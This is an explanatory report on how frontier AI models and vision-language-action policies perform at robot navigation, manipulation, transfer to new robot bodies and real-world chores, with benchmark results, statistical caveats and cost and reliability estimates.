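A model passes a sub-task if its software does at least as well as the reference software, which was written with coding agents by AI experts who are not full-time roboticists. According to Anthropic, the reference falls between the least that people could do unaided and the best that a concerted effort could achieve. A model can therefore pass without matching the best navigation software available.

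Models did best at Detect and Follow, and worst at Reconstruct and Localize. Reconstruct was the only sub-task that Claude Fable 5 never passed, and the best result on it was about 47% of the reference level. Fable 5's drone headed for a wall because of a mistake in the map, and better flying would not have prevented that.

Anthropic described map building as the missing piece and expected that once a model could do it, the model would suddenly be able to do the whole job. That seems right for an occasional success. But Fable 5's average results were good enough to pass only three sub-tasks, so at least one besides Reconstruct was still unreliable, and a good map alone would not have made the drone dependable.

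Average results trailed the best ones by about six months, so Fable 5's average in mid-2026 roughly matched the best single runs of earlier models at the beginning of the year. For someone using a drone, the average matters more than the best run, because the drone gets only one attempt at each doorway.

The size of the lag depends partly on how many runs the best one is chosen from. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 80% of the reference level and a standard deviation of 15 points. The best of ten runs will typically reach about 103%, which is a pass, while the best of three will typically reach only about 93%. With fewer runs, the best results would be lower and the lag would probably seem shorter. The estimate also comes from a single benchmark that covers one office, a few people and slow flight, so it may not hold for other robots or places.

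### Steering a drone by sight

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models fly a drone without writing software or making a map. Its benchmark, DroneCATS, gives a model an instruction such as "go to the white car", the current camera image and the model's last five actions. The model can fly towards a point in the image, turn, pause to think or declare that it has arrived, and ordinary flight software carries out the action. A run counts as a success only if the model declares arrival while the drone is close to the target and has it in view.

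In simulation, the target was either still or moving, and either visible from the start or behind the drone. The table shows the four general-purpose or robotics-oriented models from the leading companies and a smaller open model. The figures for still and moving targets are averages of two task types.

| Model | Seconds per action | Still targets | Moving targets | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
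| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 | 78% | 51% | 64% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 2.0 | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 46% | 64% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 53% | 40% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 | 24% | 19% | 21% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was clearly the best at reaching still targets, but two faster models did better when the target moved. The outdoor targets travelled at only 0.3 metres per second, but they moved about a metre in the time Gemini 3.7 Flash took to choose one action. Park and colleagues attribute the difference in results to response time. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation, but the explanation fits what happened on a real drone.

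Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, brought the drone close enough to the target in 63% of runs, three times its success rate, but often failed to declare that it had arrived. In Berman and colleagues' tests with the robot dog, models made the opposite mistake, stopping and treating the job as done when the table was still more than a metre away. In both cases, the model had found the target but misjudged or failed to report its position relative to it.

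On a small physical drone, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached a still target in nine of ten flights and a moving one in none of ten. Video and command links delayed every action. Park and colleagues had trained a model with only 2 billion parameters on drone data. It took 0.6 seconds per action and reached a moving target in five of ten flights. Over 20 flights each, it succeeded 11 times and Gemini nine times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result for moving targets is stronger evidence that a fast, specialised model can beat a slower, more capable one at this kind of task.

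Park and colleagues also had one model direct four simulated drones, each flown by another model. In the hardest task, the drones had to read three numbers on separate signs, and the directing model had to add them up and send a drone into the corridor marked with the sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 80% of these runs, while no other directing model exceeded 40%. Across three directing models, a map of the drones' positions raised success on this task from 23% to 57%, but it changed little on two easier tasks. As with the compass, the models could reason well about positions that other software had worked out for them.

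Models succeed less often when they have to work out what a mission requires as well as where to fly. *MissionBench* (2026) gave 22 models a single instruction for each of 120 simulated drone missions, such as inspecting something or patrolling an area. The models had to choose routes and viewpoints and report what they found. The best model succeeded in fewer than 35% of the missions.

### Results from autumn 2026

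Newer models have improved on Drone-Bench. In September 2026, *危險無人機？*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (世界新聞網), reported scores above 90% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, almost as good as the human-written code. The newspaper did not give results for each sub-task, so the models may still build maps far worse than the reference. If the score is an average of the five sub-tasks, each capped at 100%, a model that passes four and gets 47% on Reconstruct would already score 89%.

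The evidence of progress is stronger for simple navigation. In November, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) had nine models write code to direct a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each task and could keep only their notes and code. The scored runs used ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, so a memorised route would not have been enough.

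In Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, models often had more trouble picking up objects than reaching them. All nine models got full marks for moving through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. Their overall scores ranged from 29.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 71.0 for GPT-6.2 Astra, largely because other tasks required them to handle objects. No model got any laundry into a washing machine.

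The warehouse result doesn't show that the same models could complete the office loop. In the warehouse, models could practise and write navigation code in advance, whereas models in the office steered a physical robot from its camera images. Every model also got a perfect score in the warehouse, so the task was too easy to show where their navigation fails.

Frontier models can still have a lot of trouble navigating physical surroundings. In September, three researchers connected GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 to a full-sized car, a Toyota Corolla, and asked each to drive a course of less than 150 metres marked with cones in a car park. The models received GPS positions, the steering angle and camera images, and a person sat ready to brake. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină*, a Romanian news report, only GPT-6 Astra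 finished. It needed two attempts and about five minutes, averaging 1.5 kilometres per hour.

Most of the other attempts ended before the first bend, although GPS gave the models the car's approximate position. The researchers said the main difficulty was seeing which way the lane between the cones went. After one failure, Grok wrote that the camera's perspective had made the car seem narrower than it was, and that what looked like a clear path led to a planter, a wall or a cone.

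## Using trained robot policies on a new body

Folding a shirt requires a correction about every half second, and most frontier models take longer than that to reply. They can still do the task by delegating the movements to a vision-language-action model (VLA), though a VLA may fail on a robot unlike those in its training data. Developers have made VLAs easier to transfer between robots, mainly by training them on many robots at once. Frontier models have also become better at directing VLAs, although a frontier model that intervenes too often does worse than the VLA would alone.

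### How a VLA produces a movement

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters that the US start-up Physical Intelligence built for many kinds of robot arm. It takes pictures from up to four cameras, usually one facing the scene and one on each wrist. Each camera can supply six frames taken a second apart, so the policy has a short record of what just happened. It also takes the robot's joint readings, a text instruction such as "peel vegetables", and the current step, such as "pick up the peeler".

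A vision-language model from Google's open Gemma 3 family processes these inputs. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces an action chunk, a list of 50 successive targets for the joints.

The action expert starts from 50 steps of random numbers and refines them in five rounds, using a method called flow matching. This method lets the policy follow one path when people solve a task in more than one way. If half of the human operators reached round the left of a cup and half round the right, a simpler network that predicted the average movement would produce a path straight through the cup.

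Most of Physical Intelligence's robots take 50 commands a second, so one chunk covers a second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a newer chunk, so the policy corrects itself two or three times a second. Computing a chunk takes 0.04 to 0.13 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

On a humanoid, a VLA may depend on another policy for balance. *CLIFT* (2026) fine-tuned a Google VLA that sets joint angles for the arms and hands but only a walking velocity and a heading for the lower body. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, converts these into commands for every joint. The VLA plans 1.6 seconds of motion at a time and replans only after the robot has finished it. If an object slips just after the motion begins, the VLA can't react until more than a second later.

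Developers train a VLA mostly on demonstrations, in which people steer a robot through a task by remote control. Training adjusts the network to increase this quantity, averaged over all the recordings:

log π(next actions | recent images and joint readings, instruction)

Here π is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded actions. The formula rewards the policy for matching what the operator did with that robot and those cameras. It does not separate the parts of a movement that depend on the task from the parts that depend on the robot's body.

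### What has to change on another robot

Suppose a mug stands 50 centimetres in front of the camera, and someone moves the camera 5 centimetres to the left. The mug now appears about 6 degrees further right in the picture. A policy that learned to match positions in the picture with arm poses will reach about 5 centimetres to the side of the mug.

Joint commands cause similar errors. Turning a shoulder by 0.1 radians moves the gripper 4 centimetres if the arm is extended 40 centimetres, but 8 centimetres if it is extended 80. Two six-joint arms with simple grippers need 14 numbers per step, one for each joint and gripper, so a policy trained on them has no output for a seventh joint on either arm. Hands are harder still, because one number can set how far a two-fingered gripper opens but can't describe a pose for a hand with 22 degrees of freedom.

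Developers can avoid some of this by having the policy output gripper positions instead of joint angles. "3 centimetres forward" then means the same on a long arm as on a short one, and inverse kinematics supplies the joint angles. However, gripper targets had no clear advantage when Ai and colleagues compared the two formats on new combinations of robot and task, using earlier versions of their model. A likely reason is that the best place and angle for a grasp also depend on the arm.

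The command rate also matters. Physical Intelligence's UR5e, an industrial arm, takes 20 commands a second instead of 50, so the same 50-step chunk lasts 2.5 seconds instead of one. A policy whose actions were timed for 50 commands a second would move the arm at less than half the intended speed.

### Why training on many robots helps

If all the folding data comes from one robot, a network has little basis for distinguishing what folding requires from what that robot's arms require. Recordings of several robots doing the same task help it learn what stays the same when the body changes, while recordings of one robot doing many tasks help it learn how that body moves. A network trained on both may be able to perform a task on a robot that was never recorded doing it, such as folding on a robot that has only packed bags.

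Researchers first needed enough data from different robots. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment collaboration published a collection of robot datasets, along with the RT-X models trained on it. *WLA³* (2026) describes several later systems, which differ in how they make movements on different robots comparable. Qwen-RobotManip expresses gripper movements relative to the camera, GR00T N1.7 expresses them relative to the gripper's current pose, and Being-H0.5 assigns corresponding parts of different robots to the same output slot. WLA³ itself trains on compressed descriptions of local motion, which can come from any data source, and keeps each robot's commands in that robot's own format.

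The variety of tasks in the data also matters. When Ai and colleagues retrained π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data, it became much worse at short tasks it had not been trained on. Retraining it without a random fifth did far less harm, so the difference came from variety rather than the amount of data. The test used new tasks, not new robots, so it is only indirect evidence about transfer between bodies.

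### Gemini Robotics 2 on three set-ups

Google DeepMind released three robotics models on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the main vision-language-action (VLA) model as the company's first to control an entire humanoid, whereas earlier versions moved only the upper body. In one example, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf.

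Google DeepMind used the same checkpoint, or saved version of the network, on three set-ups. Two were the Apollo 2 with different hands, and the third was a two-armed Franka Duo with a gripper. The success rates below come from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, which took them from Google DeepMind's charts.

| Set-up | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf 76.3%, from a table 68.4%, from the floor 45.7% |
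| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a bulb 92%, tying a trash bag 44%, ziplock bag 40%, screwing in a bulb 36%, dustpan 32% |
| Franka Duo with a Robotiq gripper | Precise insertion 89.6%, sorting tools into kits 78.9%, general pick and place 74.2% |

Humanoid Guide interprets the figures as a gap between reliable grippers and fragile five-fingered hands. The gap is plausible, but the hands and the gripper did different tasks, so the table doesn't show how large it is. The two bulb tasks make a better comparison because they use the same hand and object. Success falls from 92% for unscrewing a bulb to 36% for screwing one in, probably because the hand has to line the bulb up with the socket first.

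The single checkpoint shows that one network can control quite different bodies. But Google DeepMind did not present any of the three set-ups as new to the model, so the result is not evidence that the network can control a body it was never trained on.

### Adapting to a new robot in hours

The smallest of the three models, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, runs on the robot's own computer and is a better test of adaptation. Parada writes that it adapts to new two-armed robots in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even when their shapes, sensors and degrees of freedom differ drastically from those of the robots it was trained on. Recording 200 one-minute demonstrations would take a little over three hours.

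Its predecessor came out in June 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) trained it only for ALOHA robots, a two-armed research platform, and then adapted it to a pair of Franka arms and the Apollo humanoid. The company later tested both versions on robots it had left out of training until the adaptation stage.

| New robot | First version, least to most data | Second version, least to most data |
|---|---|---|
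| SO101 | 0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

These results, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), are a large improvement in about a year but still far from reliable. On the SO101, nearly half of the attempts failed even after the most training. All four SO101 figures are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each may be based on as few as 15 attempts. If so, the true success rate behind the 53.3% figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

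The company plotted success against the average number of hours per task. This suggests that users have to provide data for each task, and that a robot that has learned to pack a box after a few hours may not be able to unpack one. Google DeepMind says the model generalises poorly to tasks unlike those in training and has difficulty controlling robots with many degrees of freedom. It evaluated the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots.

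The few hours also exclude work done before the demonstrations. Somebody has to connect the cameras, set up remote control and work out what each command does. An undocumented robot would need system identification first.

### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar arm

Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested whether π0.7 could fold a T-shirt with the company's two-armed UR5e system without any new data. The company had collected most of its folding demonstrations on small, light, two-armed robots and none on the UR5e system. The UR5e's arms are much longer and heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge.

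The robot succeeded in 80% of its attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of remote control, each tried three times and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had folded shirts with the small robots but never with the UR5e, and they got no practice. With about 30 human attempts, the operators' true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 63% to 90%, so the two results are comparable but not necessarily equal. The operators scored slightly higher on partial progress, with 90.9% against the robot's 85.6%.

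People operating the small robots often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. A second network helped by generating subgoal images, which are pictures of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. The 80% figure comes from runs with these images, and the policy folded less well without them.

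The training data included the same UR5e system doing other jobs, such as putting a pouch in a backpack and stacking food containers. Only the combination of robot and task was new in the result that Ai and colleagues call zero-shot. A company that buys an arm absent from the training data can't expect 80% based on this experiment.

Tasks from the training data often succeeded more than 90% of the time, while new tasks and new pairings of task and robot succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

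### The dispute over the air fryer

Critics have questioned how new some of π0.7's other tasks were. In one demonstration, the robot fails to load a sweet potato into an air fryer when it gets only the overall request, but it can succeed when a person talks it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers can then train another policy on those instructions so that the robot does the task without a coach. Teaching a task this way takes little work because nobody has to steer the arms.

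Physical Intelligence presented the air fryer as evidence that the policy combines old skills in new ways. It reported finding only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some from DROID, a public dataset. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a DROID video shows a Franka arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. That is nearly the same task with a different object. The company replied in effect that the episodes were "quite different" from what its mobile robot did.

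Ai and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain which tasks are new in a dataset this large, since a related movement may appear under another label or as part of another task. They argue that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is new or a recombination of familiar parts. That is reasonable if the goal is to get a sweet potato cooked, but the argument is weaker when the question is how well the policy will work on a machine for which no similar recordings exist.

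The shirt-folding result is more convincing than the air fryer result. The company knows which robots it used to collect folding data, so it can check that a robot has no folding recordings. Checking that nothing in the data resembles opening an air fryer is much harder.

### When a frontier model supervises

A VLA turns instructions into movements, but it may repeat a failed grasp or follow an instruction that no longer fits the scene. A frontier model might detect these errors. Berman and colleagues tested this in Embody with MolmoAct, a VLA that controlled a simulated Franka arm. At each step, MolmoAct generated seven numbers specifying the arm's next movement, and the frontier model could accept, edit or replace them.

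On the 40 standard LIBERO household tasks, every model completed far more by supervising MolmoAct than the 0 to 5.5% it completed by moving the arm itself. But Berman and colleagues found that every model also did worse than MolmoAct did without a supervisor. Older models lost most of MolmoAct's success rate, while the best newer ones preserved most of it.

A few bad corrections can do this much damage. Suppose a VLA would finish a task 90% of the time on its own, but a supervisor makes ten unnecessary changes during the attempt, each with a 5% chance of ruining it. All ten changes are harmless 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the overall success rate falls to 54%.

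Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the suite overall, did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the familiar tasks because it more often overrode MolmoAct when deferring would have worked. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used MolmoAct's proposed action unchanged more often than any other model. That alone does not prove good judgement, since a model that accepted every proposal would score as well as MolmoAct.

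The researchers therefore added three tasks that MolmoAct never completed on its own. Opus 4 and 4.1 still followed MolmoAct about as closely as before, which suggests they could not tell good advice from bad. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did somewhat better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant portion of its attempts. Its readiness to intervene apparently helped on these tasks, although it had hurt performance on familiar ones.

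Each model had only 36 attempts at these tasks, and one lucky success counts as an improvement over a policy that never succeeds. The tasks also reused scenes and an arm from MolmoAct's training, so the test measured whether a frontier model can extend a policy to new tasks. It provides no evidence about using a policy on a new robot body.

### A stronger model and a looser arrangement

By October 2026, a frontier model and a trained policy could do better together than either did alone. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 26 tasks with a simulated two-armed mobile robot. The model could move the grippers and base directly, or hand control to a trained policy for a chosen number of steps and then look at the result, without judging each proposed movement.

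| In control | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence | 41.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.7% |
| InternW0-Δ | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 | 53.0% |
| OpenWAM-α, the best policy compared | 55.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra with InternW0-Δ | 56.0% |

InternW0-Δ and OpenWAM-α are world action models, which learn to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. GPT-6 Astra gained about 6 to 9 points when it could call a policy, and each policy gained 7 to 12 points when GPT-6 Astra controlled its use. Calling a policy also more than halved the number of tokens used per success. The lead over OpenWAM-α is too small to be meaningful.

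GPT-6 Astra's result without a policy is remarkable given how rarely models completed tasks on the arm in Embody, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly. In this test, the model had an annotated demonstration of each task, made from one training recording, and the simulator advanced only when the robot moved, so slow replies carried no penalty.

GPT-6 Astra and the trained policies were good at different things. Alone, the model completed 73.2% of short tasks, 27.3% of long tasks and 11.3% of tasks that required precise contact. Calling a policy helped with long tasks and two-arm tasks where the policy was competent. It did not solve the precise contact tasks, because neither the model nor the policies were good at them.

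Using either GPT-6 Astra or the policy alone, whichever did better on each task, would also have scored higher than combining them, but GPT-6 Astra handed over most of the movement even on tasks where the policy rarely succeeded. Yao and colleagues traced other failures to the handover. The policy always received the instruction for the whole task, so GPT-6 Astra could not have it do only the next step. When GPT-6 Astra took back control, it often failed to keep the gripper closed, and the robot dropped what it was holding.

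Better software could fix some of this, for example by passing the next step to the policy as its instruction and keeping the gripper closed during the handover. Choosing when to call the policy is harder because the model has to learn how good the policy is at each job. The same problem led to the unnecessary corrections in Embody.

### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google sells a model designed for this supervising role, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for embodied reasoning). It outputs text and never motor commands. It is the third member of the July family and also flew drones in Park and colleagues' tests. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it is based on the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash, with extra training on tasks about the physical world.

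A developer gives ER 2 a list of tools, which can include a VLA, a robot's navigation functions or a web search. ER 2 processes live video, selects which tool to call and detects when each step is finished. In a demonstration, Google connected ER 2 to the existing navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, and had the robot fetch a snack on request.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model directed tools better than its predecessor in three settings: with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person steering the robot in place of a VLA. The third setting is especially useful because a skilled person rarely fumbles a simple grasp, so most of the remaining failures should come from the model's planning.

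Detecting when a step has failed can matter more than doing the step well. If a task has five steps that are each 90% reliable, the whole task succeeds 59% of the time. A supervisor that detects every failure and repeats the failed step once raises each step's success rate to 99% and the whole task's to 95%. If the supervisor misses half of the failures, the task succeeds only about 75% of the time.

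ER 2's results on following progress are mixed. It placed video frames in the correct one of five bands, from just started to nearly finished, 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and did better than competing models. Hansen and Xu also report 91.3% accuracy at finding the moment when an event happens, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That timing is adequate for deciding when to start the next step but poor for stopping a pour, because at 50 millilitres a second, a one-second error could overfill a cup.

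Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport.

### Programs that call robot skills

A coding agent can also direct a robot by writing a program that calls ready-made functions, often known as skills or primitives. One function might return the position of a mug, another might grasp it, and a third might run a VLA or a walking policy.

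This approach became known as Code as Policies after a 2023 paper of that name. Its programs are limited to what the available functions allow. *SimEX* (2026) notes that programs written in a single pass, without trial and error on the robot, often depend on functions that users have carefully designed for perception, motion planning and grasping. Someone has to supply these functions again for each new robot.

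*CaP-X* (2026) tests how much of an agent's success comes from these functions by having frontier models write programs at several levels of abstraction, from high-level skills to basic operations. According to the summary in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), high-level functions helped small models the most, which makes sense because a strong model can write some of the missing code itself. Agents working with basic functions became much more robust when they could take several turns, receive structured feedback on what their code had done, and compare images from before and after. With these aids and no extra training, an agent came close to human reliability on several tasks, including some on real robots.

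Perception errors remain hard to overcome. If a function returns the position of the wrong mug, the rest of the program can run correctly and still move the wrong mug. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) argues that such programs use the output of their perception functions without checking it, so the accuracy of those functions limits how much rewriting the program can help. Comparing images helps only partly, because the model that compares them may misread them too.

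The choice of functions can also determine whether a task is possible. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes GenCHiP, a system in which the generated program can set how stiffly the arm holds its position. Suppose a peg is 2 millimetres out of line with its hole. An arm with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre pushes sideways with 20 newtons and may jam the peg, while an arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre pushes with 1 newton and lets the peg slide in. Adding this setting and estimates of the objects' positions raised performance on precise contact tasks more than threefold on one benchmark and fourfold on another.

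Similar programs can control legged robots. The same review describes agents that combine trained skills for a four-legged robot. In another system it describes, HuGo, a model writes the high-level code for a humanoid while a fixed controller moves the whole body. HuGo also worked on a physical robot.

Agents can also help create the skills. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra press lift buttons with a robot, then turned a routine it had written into reusable skills. One skill makes a short movement and returns an image to the model. Another repeats movements and checks the camera until the button lights up, so the model doesn't have to reply between movements. In simulation, these skills made the final approach faster.

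He et al. also gave the agent either the robot's geometry and camera details or a recording of a successful simulated attempt. Either one shortened the task, both in simulation and on a calibrated physical robot. Each condition had three trials, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The recording is an interesting alternative to documentation because an agent might produce one itself in a simulator before operating the physical robot.

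### Testing a model with its tools

Berman and colleagues argue from their VLA results that safety tests of a model in isolation "will understate what it can do once embedded in a robotic stack". Anyone who deploys a model on a robot will probably give it a trained policy. An evaluator who tests only how well the model commands motor torques may conclude that it can do very little in the physical world, when with one it could already do a good deal.

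The argument is a sound warning about what a whole system can do. But MolmoAct completed more household tasks without a supervisor than with one, so on familiar tasks the danger or usefulness comes mostly from the policy. To find out what the model contributes, an evaluator has to test the policy alone, the model alone and the two together, as Yao and colleagues did.

Walking policies are widely available for most commercial robot dogs, so a realistic test of a model on a Go2 should include one. An unusual arm or a newly built machine may have no trained policy, so the user would need to adapt a VLA with new demonstrations or hope that its skills transfer. Embody and EBench used policies on robots the policies had already been trained on. Neither tested whether a frontier model could help adapt a policy to a new body, for example by choosing which demonstrations to collect or detecting a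 misplaced camera.

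## How reliable and affordable robots are in real work

A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will usually fail at a job with 20 steps. Employers and households need the whole job done at a price they can accept. By late 2026, robots met both requirements in some warehouses, but a humanoid sent into unfamiliar homes still failed at nearly half of its chores. People remained cheaper for most physical work.

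### From one step to a whole job

If a job has n steps, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went, then:

chance of finishing the job = pⁿ

| Success per step | 20 steps | 61 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 4% |
| 99% | 82% | 54% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% |

The last column matches a real task that the US company Figure showed in January 2026, in which a humanoid controlled by its Helix 02 model emptied, refilled and started a dishwasher. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) reported that the robot carried out 61 actions in four minutes without help. To finish the task nine times out of ten, it would have to succeed at 99.8% of its actions. One successful run is weak evidence of that, since a robot with 99% success per action would also finish more than half the time.

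Robots need to be more reliable when they repeat a task many times. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* points out that it is much easier to build a robot that does a task once than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years. A robot that picks 1,000 items a day fails ten times a day at 99% reliability and once a day at 99.9%.

How much a failure matters depends on the job. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, describes a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. That is about five badly folded napkins, which a laundry can fold again. A delivery robot that got stuck in the road five times a day would be a serious problem.

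### Errors a robot can undo

The formula assumes that one failed step ends the job, but a robot can often try again. A robot that succeeds at 95% of its attempts finishes a 20-step job 36% of the time without retries and 95% of the time with one retry per step, provided its failed attempts do no damage.

If one failure in five does lasting damage, such as breaking a glass, a retry can help with only the other four. Success per step is then 98.8%, and the robot finishes the job 79% of the time. Unlimited retries would raise this only to 81%. Once a robot can retry, avoiding damage helps more than further attempts do. Cooking is hard partly because many timing mistakes, such as overcooking pasta, can't be undone.

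Retries also help less if the robot fails for the same reason each time. A robot that has misjudged where a cup is will miss it again unless it changes something. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Figure demonstration in which a humanoid missed the last object it had to collect, then tried again from another angle and picked it up.

When the robot can't recover, a person may have to help. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse items, calls for help on the rare items it can't handle. Suppose such a robot moves 200 items an hour and each call takes a worker two minutes. At 99% reliability it needs four minutes of help an hour, so one worker could look after up to 15 robots. At 95% it needs 20 minutes, so one worker could look after only three. The last few percentage points of reliability therefore affect how much the robots save in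 wages.

Home robots may come with similar help. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid that will have basic autonomy at first. Owners can book a remote expert for chores that are unfamiliar or too complicated for the robot. This makes NEO more useful, but it lets a stranger see inside the house, and somebody has to pay the expert.

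### Epoch AI's assessment

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them in ordinary use. They considered only autonomous robots, which excludes most industrial robots because those repeat scripted movements. For each task, they judged whichever robot did best. The table shows twelve of the tasks. The other two involve assembly and fall in the bottom two categories.

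| Category | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | In commercial use with proven economic value | Picking varied warehouse items, underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Delivering food, transporting a person through a building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills work reasonably reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
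| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills work, under severe constraints | Inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research | Only fragments of the task have worked | Cooking simple meals |

Navigation was the most mature skill. Frontier models got lost in an office corridor, but the deployed robots use purpose-built navigation software and mostly work in areas that someone has already mapped. Navigation also requires less precision than picking things up. A robot can still cross a room if it is 10 centimetres off course, but it can't pick up a glass if its reach is off by that much.

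The deployments are narrower than their labels may suggest. Food-delivery robots work in small zones in a few cities. Autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, but they may follow fixed routes.

In warehouses, robots handle thousands of kinds of objects because the work is simple and the building can be designed around them. Vulcan works at close to human speed, in an area without people. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. It apparently unloads heavy boxes faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place.

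Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that such robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. At 1,000 picks a day, that is the difference between ten failures a day and one, and interviews can't establish which figure is right. For underwater vehicles, they inferred reliability from years of commercial use. That use is good evidence that customers find the vehicles worth paying for, but customers may tolerate some failures or have people deal with them.

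Household work was further behind. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check, but towels are much more uniform than a family's laundry. Robots had loaded dishwashers, wiped counters and put utensils away, but no single robot had combined these jobs to clean a whole kitchen. Robots had also put earphones in their case and turned keys in locks, which require precise insertion, but they usually took three to five times as long as a person. Physical Intelligence averaged about 52% on its attempts at the Humanoid Olympics, a set of challenge tasks for robots.

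Most demonstrations in the report used robots that developers had fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that a robot can handle new objects, places or tasks unless a test explicitly shows it. Laundry and tidying were the exceptions. Physical Intelligence trained one model on data from about 104 homes, and it did nearly as well in new homes as a model trained in those homes. A later model folded 50 items it had never seen, in a home it had never seen.

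A warehouse robot often doesn't need to transfer its skills to new settings. The warehouse can keep its shelves, lighting and containers the same for years, so a robot that works only there can still pay for itself. At home, the owner buys new towels and moves the sofa, and retraining a robot each time would be more work than doing the chore by hand.

Rivière and Denain treat speed as a smaller obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This is true in a home, where the laundry can take all afternoon, but less convincing for a business. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so in 20 hours they do as much as a person does in two to seven. To match a person's eight-hour shift in that time, a robot needs at least 40% of human speed. DYNA's napkin folder works at 60%, but Figure's package sorter works at only about a quarter of human speed.

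Some of these ratings are now out of date. In February no robot had closed a trash bag, but by July Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 was tying bags closed in 44% of its attempts.

### Three chores in thirty homes

The largest advance in transfer since then came from Figure. On 17 September 2026 its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put robots to work in them "without any new training". The robots ran a new model, Helix 2.5, and had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed.

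They completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. It had to fold each towel within three minutes, with the four corners within an inch of one another. To make the bed, it had to leave the cover smooth and get the pillows and both top corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed. The evaluation was blind and gave no partial credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if anyone stepped in for safety.

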